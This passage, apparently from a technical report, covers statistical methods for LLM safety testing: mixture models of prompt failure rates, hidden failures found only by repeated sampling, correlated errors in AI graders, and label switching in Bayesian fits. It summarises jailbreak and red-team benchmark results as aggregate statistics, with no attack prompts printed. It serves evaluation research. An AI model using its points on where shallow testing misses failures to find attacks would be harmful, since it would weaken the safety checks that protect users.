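runs per prompt: three for two classes and five for three. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) credits the statistician Henry Teicher with proving that this many runs is also sufficient, apart from the numbering of the classes. Different checks can separate more classes than the same number of repeats. Eight classes need 15 runs, whereas seven different yes-or-no checks are generally enough.

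The two systems below have the same average attack success rate and the same results over two runs.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-prone prompts | 10% | 20% |
| Their failure rate | 64% | 46% |
| Failure rate of the other prompts | 4% | 1% |
| Average attack success rate | 10% | 10% |
| Two runs: no failures, one, two | 84.2%, 11.5%, 4.2% | 84.2%, 11.5%, 4.2% |
| Three runs: no failures, one, two, three | 80.1%, 12.4%, 4.8%, 2.6% | 80.8%, 10.4%, 6.9%, 1.9% |
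| Prompts that fail at least once in 20 runs | 60% | 35% |

An attacker who can try each prompt 20 times will succeed on far more prompts against system A than against system B. Repairing the failure-prone class would remove 92% of system B's failures but only 64% of system A's. A tester with two runs per prompt could not tell which system they had, even with a million prompts.

A third run makes the systems distinguishable in principle, but the difference is small. The results would typically favour the right description by only about two to one with 100 prompts, and by several hundred to one with 1,000.

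*Mixtures of Experts Models* shows that a Bayesian analysis can fail to determine the classes' success probabilities when each unit has too few runs. Its simulations divided 500 runs into either two runs on each of 250 units or five on each of 100. The two classes had success probabilities of 0.27 and 0.82. With five runs per unit, the posterior draws clustered around the true pair of values and the same pair with the class numbers swapped. With two, the draws spread along two long curves, and renumbering the classes did not help. A program that returns only the best fit would hide this problem, because it would report one point on a curve as if it were the answer. A tester who wants to find classes with a fixed number of runs should therefore use fewer prompts, if necessary, to reach the minimum number of runs on each.

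### Prompts that fail only under deeper sampling

Even five runs miss many failures. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance of passing all five, but a 78% chance of failing at least once in 150 runs. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested whether the prompts that pass at first contain clues about which will fail later.

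The study used 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, on two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. Each prompt got five runs and then a separate set of 150. A hidden failure is a prompt with no failures in the first five runs and at least one in the 150.

Broadwater and Broadwater ranked the apparently safe prompts with gradient-boosted trees, which add together many small decision trees and are not a mixture model. They gave the model an embedding of each prompt, 35 simple features of its text, and the results of the first five runs for other prompts. They never trained it on a prompt with the same intent as the one it was scoring, or on any result from the 150 runs.

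| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses over 5 runs | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses over 150 runs | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with no failure in 5 runs | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Hidden failures among them | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |
| Hidden failures in the top-ranked tenth | 201 (25.4% of the total) | 40 (18.7% of the total) |
| Runs per hidden failure, top-ranked tenth | 368 | 2,104 |
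| Runs per hidden failure, random selection | 935 | 3,932 |

Testing the top-ranked tenth took about 60% fewer follow-up runs per hidden failure than random selection for Qwen, and about 46% fewer for Gemma. These figures don't count the first five runs. For Qwen, a simpler rule that ranked each prompt by its similarity to the five most similar prompts that had already failed found 190 hidden failures, compared with 201 for the trees. Most hidden failures were outside the top tenth under either method, so a low rank doesn't show that a prompt is safe. Results were in the same direction in a smaller test on 313 prompts from another benchmark, StrongREJECT, but no condition had more than 21 hidden failures.

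The overall rate of unsafe responses barely changed between 5 and 150 runs. Keita Broadwater's earlier *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that failure estimates rose from near zero with few runs and then levelled off, and concludes that shallow testing systematically underestimates risk. But the expected failure rate per run does not depend on the number of runs, so a rise could come from chance or from counting prompts that have failed at least once. The AIRBench results suggest that shallow testing measures the average rate of unsafe responses well but misses many of the prompts that produce them.

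The counts also show that some prompts are more likely to fail than others. If every prompt had a 7.5% chance of failing per run, 32% of them would fail at least once in five runs and nearly all would in 150. For Qwen, 14% failed at least once in five runs and 27% in 150. Two classes of prompts could explain this, but so could failure probabilities that vary smoothly from prompt to prompt.

Recent models show a similar pattern in the number of checks they fail within one task. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between AI agents using computers, tasks with either no failed checks or at least four were systematically more common than independent failures would predict for 12 of 15 models. However, these checks are not repeated runs, and one early mistake can cause several to fail.

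A binomial mixture fitted to the first five runs could estimate how many apparently safe prompts belong to each class, but not which ones. These prompts all had zero failures, so they all get the same membership probabilities. Ranking them requires other information, such as the text that Broadwater and Broadwater used.

Some of their hidden failures are probably mistakes by the grader, GPT-4o-mini. One of the researchers scored 200 responses without seeing the grader's labels and agreed with it on 80%. The researcher judged about a fifth of the responses it had flagged to be acceptable. A prompt can count as a hidden failure because of one flagged response out of 150. If the grader wrongly flagged one acceptable response in 1,000, independently each time, 14% of prompts that never fail would still count as hidden failures. The trees learned from the same grader's labels, so they may partly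 predict which prompts lead to grading mistakes.

### Asking the same grader several times

One apparent remedy is to have the grader judge each response several times and take the majority vote. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested how much information the repeated judgements add. The unit is a response, and the indicators are the repeated judgements of it.

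Their starting point resembles Hui and Walter's model for diagnostic tests, with the response's true state, correct or incorrect, as the hidden class. Let $\theta$ be the share of responses that are correct, $\varepsilon_0$ the chance that the grader accepts an incorrect one (false acceptance), and $\varepsilon_1$ the chance that it rejects a correct one (false rejection). If the judgements are independent given the true state, the number of acceptances $k$ out of $N$ follows a mixture of two binomials:

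$$k\sim(1-\theta)\,\text{Bin}(N,\varepsilon_0)+\theta\,\text{Bin}(N,1-\varepsilon_1)$$

Three judgements are enough to identify this model, provided the grader accepts correct responses more often than incorrect ones. That condition, $\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon_1<1$, determines which class is which.

Repeated judgements are rarely independent, because some responses are harder to judge than others. A grader that doesn't recognise two algebraic expressions as equal will probably reject the answer each time. Zhang and Martinez therefore give every response its own chance of acceptance, which comes from a beta distribution with mean $\varepsilon_0$ for incorrect responses and $1-\varepsilon_1$ for correct ones. The count in each class then has a beta-binomial distribution instead of a binomial one. One extra parameter, $\rho$, is the correlation between two judgements of the same response. It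 is 0 if they are independent given the true state and 1 if they always agree. The number of independent judgements that would carry as much information as $N$ correlated ones is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

At a correlation of 0.8, ten judgements are worth 1.2 independent ones, and no number of repeats can be worth more than 1.25.

Estimating the correlation takes more data. Zhang and Martinez prove that three judgements per response are enough if the analyst already knows $\rho$. If not, four are necessary but may be too few, and five are enough for almost every set of parameter values. At a correlation of exactly 1, no number is enough. These two descriptions give identical results with four judgements:

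| | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 50% | 25% |
| False acceptance rate | 15% | 38% |
| False rejection rate | 10% | 5% |
| Correlation | 0.50 | 0.71 |

### Results on VerifyBench and against majority vote

Zhang and Martinez collected 52,500 judgements from seven open models on VerifyBench, where a grader decides whether an answer agrees with a reference and is checked against human labels. Each model judged 250 responses ten times under each of three prompts. On the easier part of the benchmark, the correlation between repeated judgements of the same response ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

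The binomial model's 95% interval for the false acceptance rate missed the value calculated from the human labels in all 42 combinations of grader, prompt and benchmark part. The model also underestimated the total error rate, $\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon_1$, in every combination, typically by 0.31. Correlated judgements produce many counts of 0 and 10, as an accurate grader would, so the binomial model's error estimates are too low.

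On the easier part, the beta-binomial model's intervals contained the true false acceptance rate in 90% of cases, partly because they were very wide. They averaged 53 percentage points, compared with 4 for the binomial model's. Intervals that wide don't overstate the precision of the estimate, but a tester can learn little from them about how often the grader errs.

How well the model recovered each response's true state depended mostly on the gap between the grader's acceptance rates for correct and incorrect responses. When the gap was above 0.8, the model estimated a higher probability of being correct for a correct response than for an incorrect one about 96% of the time. When the gap was below 0.2, it did so 48% of the time, no better than guessing. In seven cases the grader accepted incorrect responses at least as often as correct ones, and the model ranked incorrect responses above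 correct ones.

Human labels for a tenth of the responses reduced the error in the estimated share of correct responses from 0.122 to 0.027 in the cases where the gap was positive. This somewhat overstates the improvement, because the researchers chose the labelled responses to match the true proportions, which a tester wouldn't know in practice. The labels did not improve the ranking of individual responses.

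The comparison with majority vote comes from simulations, where 30% of responses were truly correct and each got ten judgements.

| Correlation between judgements | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the estimated share correct, beta-binomial (percentage points) | −0.6 | −1.2 | −1.6 | +5.3 | +8.2 |
| Average error in the estimated share correct, majority vote (percentage points) | −0.1 | +4.4 | +6.6 | +7.2 | +8.2 |
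| Responses classified correctly, beta-binomial | 99.8% | 93.8% | 89.7% | 86.8% | 86.3% |
| Responses classified correctly, majority vote | 99.6% | 92.7% | 88.5% | 86.7% | 86.5% |

The beta-binomial model estimates the overall share much better when the correlation is moderate, but it hardly improves the classification of individual responses. At a correlation of 0.90, a single judgement classifies responses as well as either method. With VerifyBench's standard prompt, six of the seven graders had correlations above 0.7 on the easier part. Asking such a grader again is therefore a poor use of money, and a human check or a second grader that makes different mistakes would probably help more.

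### Grader errors that look like a failure group

In red-team results, each run usually produces a new response, which the grader judges once. If a prompt truly fails with probability $p$, its recorded failure rate is

$$r=p\,(1-b)+(1-p)\,a$$

where $a$ is the chance that the grader flags an acceptable response and $b$ is the chance that it misses a real failure. Suppose a system fails on 2% of runs for all 1,000 prompts in a test. The grader is perfect on 900 of them but flags 30% of acceptable responses to the other 100, perhaps because careful answers on that topic contain alarming words. Those 100 prompts then have a recorded failure rate of 31%.

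A binomial mixture would report a class with a weight of 0.10 and a failure rate of 0.31. The class is a real pattern in the results, but the grader produces it. More runs would make it stand out more, and it would reappear on new prompts scored by the same grader. The tester therefore has to read some of the flagged responses.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a large effect of this kind. They applied eight types of attack to three older open models, with 50 harmful requests each. One type of attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) under a grader that counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. It succeeded in only 4 cases (2.7%) under an AI grader that also considers how specific and convincing the response is. The researchers read 50 of the responses and found that 31 merely restated the request. A grouping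 based on the first grader would have singled out this type of attack as the most serious weakness.

Neither grader was consistently stricter than the rest. For another type of attack, a third grader, a trained classifier, recorded a success rate of 0%, while the AI grader recorded 37%. Without human labels for the individual responses, these disagreements don't show which grader was right.

Repeated runs can magnify the problem. Nguyen and colleagues also sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 without an attack. With one response per request, neither the refusal-phrase grader nor the AI grader recorded a success. With 100 responses per request, the refusal-phrase grader recorded at least one success on every request, and the AI grader did so on half of them. Some of these may be real failures that a single response had missed, but some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

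### Why class weights describe the attack set

Even with a perfect grader, the size of a class depends on which prompts the red-teamers chose. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Van Doren and Ford (2025) had 26 red-teamers write 726 prompts, half of them text-only and half with an image, by design. Of these prompts, 334 concerned illegal activity, 256 unethical behaviour and 136 disinformation. If a latent class model found a class of illegal-activity prompts with a weight of 0.46, that weight would reflect the composition of the test. It would not show that 46% of attacks in the world are of this kind, let alone 46% of ordinary requests.

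The class weights also affect the membership probabilities. Suppose prompts in a failure-prone class fail on 60% of runs and all other prompts fail on 1%. The class makes up 30% of the attack set but only 0.1% of ordinary requests.

| | Attack set | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the failure-prone class | 30% | 0.1% |
| Average failure rate | 18.7% | 1.1% |
| Chance that a prompt with one failure in five runs is failure-prone | 41% | 0.2% |

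The failure probabilities within a class are more likely than its weight to carry over to ordinary use, but only if ordinary requests resemble the attackers' prompts. A tester needs a sample of real requests to estimate the weight. Testers can still use the attack set to compare systems that face the same prompts and graders. Van Doren and Ford sent every prompt to four models and found harmful-response rates from about 11% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 62% for Pixtral 12B. Comparing rates from different studies is riskier. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which system is safer rest on attack success rates that measure different things or measure them poorly.

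The way a program searches for attacks can also change how many groups an analyst finds. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) used HDBSCAN, which is not a mixture model, to cluster the queries that had succeeded against one LLM. They found 14 groups among 1,552 successes under one search setting and 24 among 4,500 under another, and they attribute the larger number of groups to the larger number of successes. The minimum group size was 15 in both analyses, so a theme too rare to form a group under the first setting could form one under the second.

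## Why class labels switch and how they are realigned

The class numbers in a latent class model are arbitrary, so the same failure group can have different numbers in different chains or change number within one chain. Statisticians call this label switching. An analyst who averages across these numberings mixes different groups under one number, so the averages can be meaningless even if the model found the right groups.

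### Every solution has K! copies

The probability of a response pattern is a sum over the classes, and the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter. If $\sigma$ is any renumbering of the classes 1 to $K$, then for every unit

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{\sigma(k)}\,f_{\sigma(k)}(y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,f_k(y)$$

The likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of these sums, so renumbering the classes leaves it unchanged too. The posterior is also unchanged if the prior is symmetric, meaning that it treats every class alike, for example by giving each failure probability the same beta distribution. There are $K!=K\times(K-1)\times\dots\times1$ ways to number $K$ classes, so every solution then has $K!$ equally probable copies: two for two classes, 24 for four and 40,320 for eight. More data doesn't remove these copies, because each new unit multiplies the likelihood by another sum that renumbering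 leaves unchanged.

Label switching is harmless in a single maximum-likelihood fit. In the example with four checks, expectation-maximisation may list the failure-prone class first or second, but the tester gets the same two profiles either way. Egidi, Pappadà and colleagues (2015), in *Relabelling in Bayesian mixture models by pivotal units*, call it a minor problem for this kind of analysis, if a problem at all.

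A Bayesian analysis usually reports posterior averages, which mix the copies. In the same example, class 1 has a weight of 0.90 in one copy and 0.10 in the other, so its average weight is 0.50. Its average probability of failing check 1 is (0.05 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.325. Class 2 has the same averages. Neither class fails check 1 at that rate, and the prompts as a whole fail it 10.5% of the time. Stan's *Label switching in mixture models* explains that the posterior mean of the weight in a symmetric two-class model is one half, whatever the data.

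### Switching within a chain and between chains

Real chains rarely visit the copies equally often, so their averages depend partly on chance. Egidi and colleagues illustrate this with three chains for a mixture of two normal distributions, using each to estimate the difference between the two means.

- One chain moves freely between the copies. The average difference is zero, which is correct for the symmetric posterior but doesn't tell the analyst how far apart the groups are.
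- Another chain never switches. It gives a useful estimate of the difference, although it has explored only one copy.
- The last chain switches once. Its average is wrong, because it depends on when the switch happened.

In the four-check example, if the labels switched after draw 700 of 1,000, averaging the draws would give the class that began as failure-prone an estimated weight of 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.34. A trace plot, which displays the sampled values in order, would show the switch as a sudden jump in all the parameters of both classes.

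When switching occurs only between chains, each chain keeps one numbering, but the numbering differs between chains. The trace plot shows separate flat bands. This is easier to repair because the analyst needs to choose only one renumbering per chain instead of one per draw.

### A worked example with known classes

Stan's *Bayesian Latent Class Models and Handling of Label Switching* shows the problem in simulated data from 1,000 respondents, who each agree or disagree with four items. The two classes have weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Four chains each produce 500 draws after warm-up.

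| | Small class, true | Small class, realigned | Large class, true | Large class, realigned | Either class, before realignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class weight | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Agrees with item 1 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Agrees with item 2 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Agrees with item 3 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Agrees with item 4 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

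Before realignment, the two classes look identical. R-hat is 5.33 for the class weights and between 2.76 and 4.51 for the item probabilities, far above the recommended limit of 1.01. The 2,000 draws have an effective sample size of about 2.

These figures alone could also mean that the chains had found different groups. To check, the case study multiplies the two classes' probabilities of agreeing with each item, because this product stays the same when the classes swap labels. R-hat is 1.00 for all four products, so the chains disagree because they label the classes differently. The trace plots show no jumps within any chain.

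After realignment, the averages are close to the true values, and each of the ten 95% intervals contains its true value. The case study also reports R-hat values of about 1.00, but these are weak evidence that the chains now agree, because the code pools the four chains and shuffles their draws before treating them as a single chain. R-hat would be close to 1 for any list of draws shuffled this way, including the draws before realignment.

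The spread of the draws is better evidence that the chains agree after realignment. An R-hat of 5.33 implies that the class weight had a standard deviation of roughly 0.06 within each chain. Across all the draws, the standard deviation was 0.29 before realignment and is about 0.06 after it, so little disagreement between chains can remain. *Relabelling Algorithms for Large Dataset Mixture Models* (Zhu and Fan, 2018) describes a more direct check, which is to keep the chains separate during realignment and then calculate R-hat across them.

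The case study also fits two classes to real answers from 319 students about whether they had cheated. Before realignment, the class weights average 0.69 and 0.31, with an R-hat of 7.81. These averages are about what we would expect if three of the four chains numbered the classes the same way and the fourth reversed them. After realignment, the weights are 0.86 and 0.14, close to the maximum-likelihood estimates of 0.84 and 0.16.

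### Ordering constraints

The simplest remedy is to number the classes by the size of one parameter. A tester could require class 1 to have the lowest probability of failing check 1, either during sampling or by renumbering each draw afterwards. This would work well in the four-check example because the two classes' failure rates on that check are far apart.

An ordering constraint works badly if the classes have similar values of the chosen parameter. Suppose the large class, with a weight of 0.90, fails a check about 30% of the time and the small class about 35%, and the posterior standard deviation of each rate is 0.05. In about 24% of draws, the small class will have the lower rate and be wrongly labeled class 1. The average weights will then be 0.71 and 0.29 instead of 0.90 and 0.10. The constraint also exaggerates the gap between the failure rates, from 5 to about 7 percentage points,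 because it always assigns the lower rate to class 1.

Jasra, Holmes and Stephens (2005), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods and the Label Switching Problem*, found this kind of distortion in a standard dataset of 82 galaxy speeds. They fitted six normal components and ordered them by their means. The estimated mean of the fifth component was 25.6 thousand kilometres per second, compared with 22.9 thousand from a more careful realignment. The fourth and fifth components had almost the same mean, so ordering by mean could not separate them.

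With many indicators, it is hard to know which parameter to order by. Jasra and colleagues say that finding a suitable constraint in such problems is almost impossible. A tester can try several constraints and look for one that gives each class a single clear peak, but two classes may differ only in a combination of checks, so that no single check reveals the difference.

### Informative priors

The analyst can instead remove the symmetry by giving the classes different priors. This makes sense when each class has a known meaning, as in the models of graders' errors, but not when the analyst is searching for unknown failure groups.

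Even with a strong prior, chains can number the classes differently. Another case study from Stan simulates 1,000 values from two normal distributions with means of 2.75 and −2.75. The prior centers the first mean at 4 and the second at −4, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. R-hat for the means is still about 50 or higher, because one of the four chains numbers the classes in reverse. With only 100 values, all four chains use the same numbering.

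The stray chain keeps the wrong numbering because the sampler can't move it to the right one. To get there, the chain would have to pass through values that fit the data terribly, and the more data there are, the worse those values fit. The case study instead says that with so much data the likelihood overwhelms the prior, leaving the wrong numbering with enough posterior probability to matter. Its own output doesn't support this, because the logarithm of the posterior density is about 180 lower in the stray chain. The prior therefore makes the wrong numbering less probable by a factor of around $10^{78}$.

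### Pivotal reordering

Relabelling algorithms renumber the classes in each draw after sampling, without changing the model. Pivotal reordering uses one good draw, usually the one with the highest posterior probability, as a reference called the pivot. For every other draw, it tests all possible class numberings and keeps the one whose weights and profiles are closest to the pivot's in Euclidean distance.

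Each draw needs two comparisons with two classes but 362,880 with nine, so *label.switching* (Papastamoulis, 2015) left the method out of a nine-class test. The distance also weights every parameter equally, so differences on uninformative indicators can obscure the differences that separate the classes.

The more serious weakness is that the method relies on one draw. If the posterior also has solutions with different groups, and not just the same groups numbered differently, the pivot represents only one of them. The algorithm will still renumber every draw to match that solution as closely as possible. Papastamoulis saw a milder distortion when fitting five classes to the lengths of 256 fish. Several other algorithms showed that the class with the longest fish sometimes had a much lower average length, but pivotal reordering followed the sampled averages so closely that it gave nearly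 the same result as ordering by length.

### Stephens's Kullback-Leibler algorithm

In 2000 the statistician Matthew Stephens published an algorithm that compares what the draws imply about the units. If two draws describe the same groups, they should give each unit similar membership probabilities once their numbering matches. Let $p_{ik}^{(t)}$ be the probability in draw $t$ that unit $i$ belongs to class $k$. The algorithm has four steps:

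1. Start with the numbering that the sampler produced.
2. Average the membership probabilities over all the draws, using the current numbering. Call the averages $q_{ik}$.
3. For each draw, choose the numbering that minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the averages,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_{ik}^{(t)}\log\frac{p_{ik}^{(t)}}{q_{ik}}$$

4. Add up the divergences for all the draws. If the total has fallen, return to step 2; otherwise stop.

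The divergence is zero when a draw matches the averages exactly, and it grows as the difference between them increases. The example below has two prompts, two classes and three draws, and the class numbers are swapped in the third draw.

| | Prompt A in class 1 | Prompt B in class 1 | Divergence, numbering kept | Divergence, numbering swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.94 |
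| Draw 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| Draw 3 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.37 | | |

The algorithm keeps the numbering in draws 1 and 2 and swaps it in draw 3. The new averages are 0.87 for prompt A and 0.17 for prompt B. Another round changes nothing, so the algorithm stops.

The algorithm is guaranteed to reach only a local minimum, so the result can depend on the starting point. If the draws were split evenly between the two numberings, all the averages would begin near 0.50, and step 3 would have almost no basis for choosing between them. Jasra and colleagues therefore recommend trying several well-spread starting points.

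The algorithm also needs a lot of memory, because it stores a probability for every unit, class and draw. With the 13,868 MMLU questions, three classes and 8,000 draws, that is 333 million numbers. Jasra and colleagues mention a version that processes the draws one at a time, which avoids storing them all.

Realignment can't make weakly separated classes more distinct. Jasra and colleagues tested the algorithm on the heights of 454 plants of two types, whose heights overlap heavily. It numbered the classes consistently, but the larger class had a weight of 0.80, compared with an estimate of 0.57 in a 1948 analysis. They think the algorithm worked and attribute the mismatch to the mixture model.

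### Matching the units' classes

A faster approach uses only each draw's class assignments. The analyst picks one draw's assignments as the pivot. For every other draw, the algorithm numbers the classes so that as many units as possible have the same class number as in the pivot. In a two-class model, if 950 of 1,000 prompts have a different class number than in the pivot, swapping the two numbers makes those 950 match.

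The program counts how many units fall into each pair of old and new classes, which for eight classes gives a table of 64 counts. The standard Hungarian algorithm then finds the best matching from that table without trying every numbering. Zhu and Fan note that the amount of computation doesn't grow with the number of parameters, which is useful when each class has dozens of indicators.

Papastamoulis compared the methods on two simulated datasets with known groups. Accuracy is the share of points placed in the correct group.

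| Method | Time, 4 groups | Accuracy, 4 groups | Time, 9 groups | Accuracy, 9 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering constraint | 0.1 s | 83% | 0.1 s | 84% |
| Pivotal reordering | 0.8 s | 94% | not run | not run |
| Matching the units' classes | 2.5 s | 94% | 9.1 s | 93% |
| Stephens's algorithm | 25.7 s | 94% | 431.3 s | 93% |

The groups overlap, so even perfect realignment would leave some points in the wrong group. The ordering constraint did worse because it used only one coordinate of each group's centre. Ordering by a combination of both coordinates raised its accuracy to 94% and 92%.

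Matching assignments also numbers the classes poorly if the pivot is poor. Some versions update the pivot as they go, but Papastamoulis warns that they may not find a good one. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo doesn't sample assignments, so the analyst has to put each unit in its most probable class before matching. If two small failure groups are not the most probable class for any prompt, both will be empty after this step, and the algorithm can't distinguish them.

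Egidi and colleagues propose using one unit per class as a marker. The analyst looks for markers that never share a class, then numbers the classes in every draw by which marker each one contains. In the four-check example, one marker could be a prompt that passes every check and the other a prompt that fails every check. They would share a class in about 0.8% of draws, and the analyst would discard those draws. With less distinct classes, the analyst might have to discard many more, and the remaining draws would make the classes look better separated than they are.

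Comparing several algorithms is a useful check, but they agree easily when the classes are distinct. In Stan's simulated example, seven algorithms classified all 1,000 respondents identically. Papastamoulis applied eight algorithms to 240 counts of a fetal lamb's movements, using a related model with four classes. In that model, each observation's class depends on the class of the previous observation. Pairs of algorithms agreed on between 72% and 99.6% of the observations. Most of the algorithms left one class empty, which suggests that four classes were too many.

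### Whether a chain that never switches has failed

Statisticians disagree about whether chains should switch labels. The posterior has $K!$ equal copies, so a chain that stays in one copy has not explored all of it. Celeux, Hurn and Robert (2000) argued in *Computational and Inferential Difficulties with Mixture Posterior Distributions* that standard samplers stay near one mode and miss others that are equally important.

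Jasra and colleagues go further and argue that a sampler must at least visit every numbering to count as converged. They simulated 100 values from four well-separated normal distributions and ran a Gibbs sampler for 150,000 sweeps after warm-up. It estimated the four means well but visited only one of the 24 numberings. They then tried tempering, which temporarily flattens the posterior so that the sampler can cross between peaks. The tempered sampler accepted only 0.7% to 3% of its long moves but visited 22 numberings.

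They worry that the Gibbs sampler might have missed other solutions. If it can't reach the relabelled copies of a solution, which are known to exist, it probably can't reach a different solution that nobody knows about. For the same reason, they don't accept renumbering the classes at random after every sweep as an easy way to produce switches. The chain then visits every copy, but it is no better at finding other solutions.

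The opposing argument is that the copies contain no new information. Even Celeux, Hurn and Robert called exploring all of them "redundant" from a statistical viewpoint. Stan's case study on normal mixtures proves the point for any quantity $f$ that doesn't depend on the numbering. It divides the possible parameter values into $K!$ regions, one for each ordering of a chosen parameter. Renumbering turns any region into any other without changing the posterior density or the value of $f$, so $f$ has the same average in every region:

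$$E[f]=\frac{1}{K!}\sum_{\sigma}E[f\mid\text{region }\sigma]=E[f\mid\text{one region}]$$

An analyst who explores one region fully therefore gets the same answer as one who explores them all. The proof doesn't cover the weight or profile of a particular class, since these depend on how the classes are numbered, so an ordering constraint can be valid for predictions and still distort the classes. *Interpretation and inference in mixture models: Simple MCMC works* (2007) likewise warns that answering questions about particular classes requires valid constraints and may require a very large sample.

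Requiring a sampler to visit every copy is generally impractical. Ten classes have 3.6 million copies, far more than the number of draws in most analyses. Jasra and colleagues themselves describe visiting 22 of 24 copies as more than satisfactory. The requirement is also harder to meet when classes are distinct. In Jasra and colleagues' simulation, the Gibbs sampler couldn't swap neighbouring groups because they were more than five standard deviations apart. An ordinary sampler switches most easily when classes are nearly alike, so frequent switching may mean the groups are poorly separated.

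Exploring one numbering of the classes is enough if the posterior contains only one solution, repeated under different numberings. A single chain that never switches can't establish this, but running several chains from scattered starting points gives some evidence. In Stan's simulated example, some chains settled on one numbering and some on the other, but they all found the same two classes.

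## Competing solutions, empty classes and stuck chains

Renumbering the classes makes two chains agree only if both found the same classes. The chains may instead have reached different groupings that fit about equally well, or degenerate solutions, in which a class is empty or duplicates another. The class weights below show how each case might look.

| Why the chains disagree | Weights in chain A | Weights in chain B | After renumbering |
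|---|---|---|---|
| Same classes, different numbers | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.90 | Weights and profiles agree |
| Different groupings | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | Weights agree but profiles don't |
| Degenerate solutions | 0.90, 0.10, 0.00 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | Weights differ, though both chains may describe the same two groups |

### The same failures sorted by type or by severity

Suppose 40 prompts each fail on two runs, and a grader puts every failure into one of four categories. The prompts are the units and the two runs are the indicators.

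| First run | Second run: minor falsehood | Serious falsehood | Minor privacy leak | Serious privacy leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor falsehood | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Serious falsehood | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Minor privacy leak | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Serious privacy leak | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Sixteen prompts fail in the same way twice, where we would expect ten if the runs were unrelated. In a two-class model, the excess must come from differences between two kinds of prompt, and several different pairs of classes could produce it.

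The categories are invented, but the counts come from the "100 Swiss francs" problem, named after the prize the mathematician Bernd Sturmfels offered in 2005 for a rigorous solution. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Latent Class Models For Contingency Table Data*, Fienberg, Rinaldo and colleagues (2007) fitted two classes to this table from several starting points and found seven different solutions.

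| What separates the two classes | Number of solutions | Log-likelihood below the best |
|---|---|---|
| Type (falsehoods or leaks) | 1 | 0 |
| Severity (minor or serious) | 1 | 0 |
| Minor falsehoods and serious leaks, or the reverse | 1 | 0 |
| One category, or the other three | 4 | 0.05 |

Sorting by type and sorting by severity give the data exactly the same probability. A tester who saw only one of these solutions could report it as the structure of the failures, because its likelihood would not show that another solution fits equally well. These two solutions make the data only 6% more probable than the other four do.

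If the tester collected more prompts and the proportions stayed the same, the four weaker solutions would fall further behind, but the three-way tie would remain. Real tables are rarely this symmetrical, but in a small sample one result can decide which grouping fits best. If one prompt that produced a minor falsehood and then a serious one had produced a minor leak the second time, the data would favour severity over type by about two to one.

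Two runs are also too few to determine the class sizes. When the model sorts the prompts by type, a 50/50 split fits exactly as well as a 57/43 split.

Competing solutions also occur in large, irregular datasets. Fienberg and colleagues fitted two classes to a survey that asked older Americans 16 yes-or-no questions about everyday activities, such as dressing and managing money. The likelihood had two peaks and was fairly flat around the higher one.

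### Local maxima and random starts

Expectation-maximisation improves whatever solution it starts with. If the starting profiles give class 1 slightly more falsehoods than class 2, the E step gives prompts with falsehoods a higher membership in class 1, and the M step then raises that class's falsehood rate further. If the starting profiles instead differ slightly in severity, the same process widens that difference and ends at the other solution. The algorithm can't move from one solution to the other because the solutions in between fit worse.

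*Maximum likelihood estimation of the Latent Class Model through model boundary decomposition* (Allman, Baños Cervantes and colleagues, 2017) shows how to calculate the best solution exactly for a very small model with two classes and three yes-or-no indicators. For larger models, analysts rely on many random starts. *Item selection by Latent Class-based methods* (2014) uses more random starts for models with more classes.

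Hundreds of starts are common. *Advancing clustering methods in physics education research* (2025) used 200, ran each for a fixed number of rounds, and continued only the best 100 to the end. For some models it used 2,000 starts and continued the best 500. Short first runs can also expose bad solutions early, and *Handling non-ignorable dropouts in longitudinal data* (2014) recommends watching the class proportions to spot them. *A two-step estimator for multilevel latent class analysis with covariates* (2023) notes that more refined starting values, such as those from a preliminary clustering, often do better than random ones.

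The statistical program Mplus gives a warning when only one start reaches the best likelihood. In *Random Starts*, a thread on the program's forum, Lee (2007) got this warning with four classes and 500 starts. Bengt Muthén, one of the program's developers, advised adding starts until the best value recurs. Even when it does, the program's instructions are to rerun the model with at least twice as many starts. In a 2018 thread, *Why LCA affected by order of indicato...*, a user's best value was reported as repeated, but the results still changed with the order of the indicators, an order that shouldn't matter.

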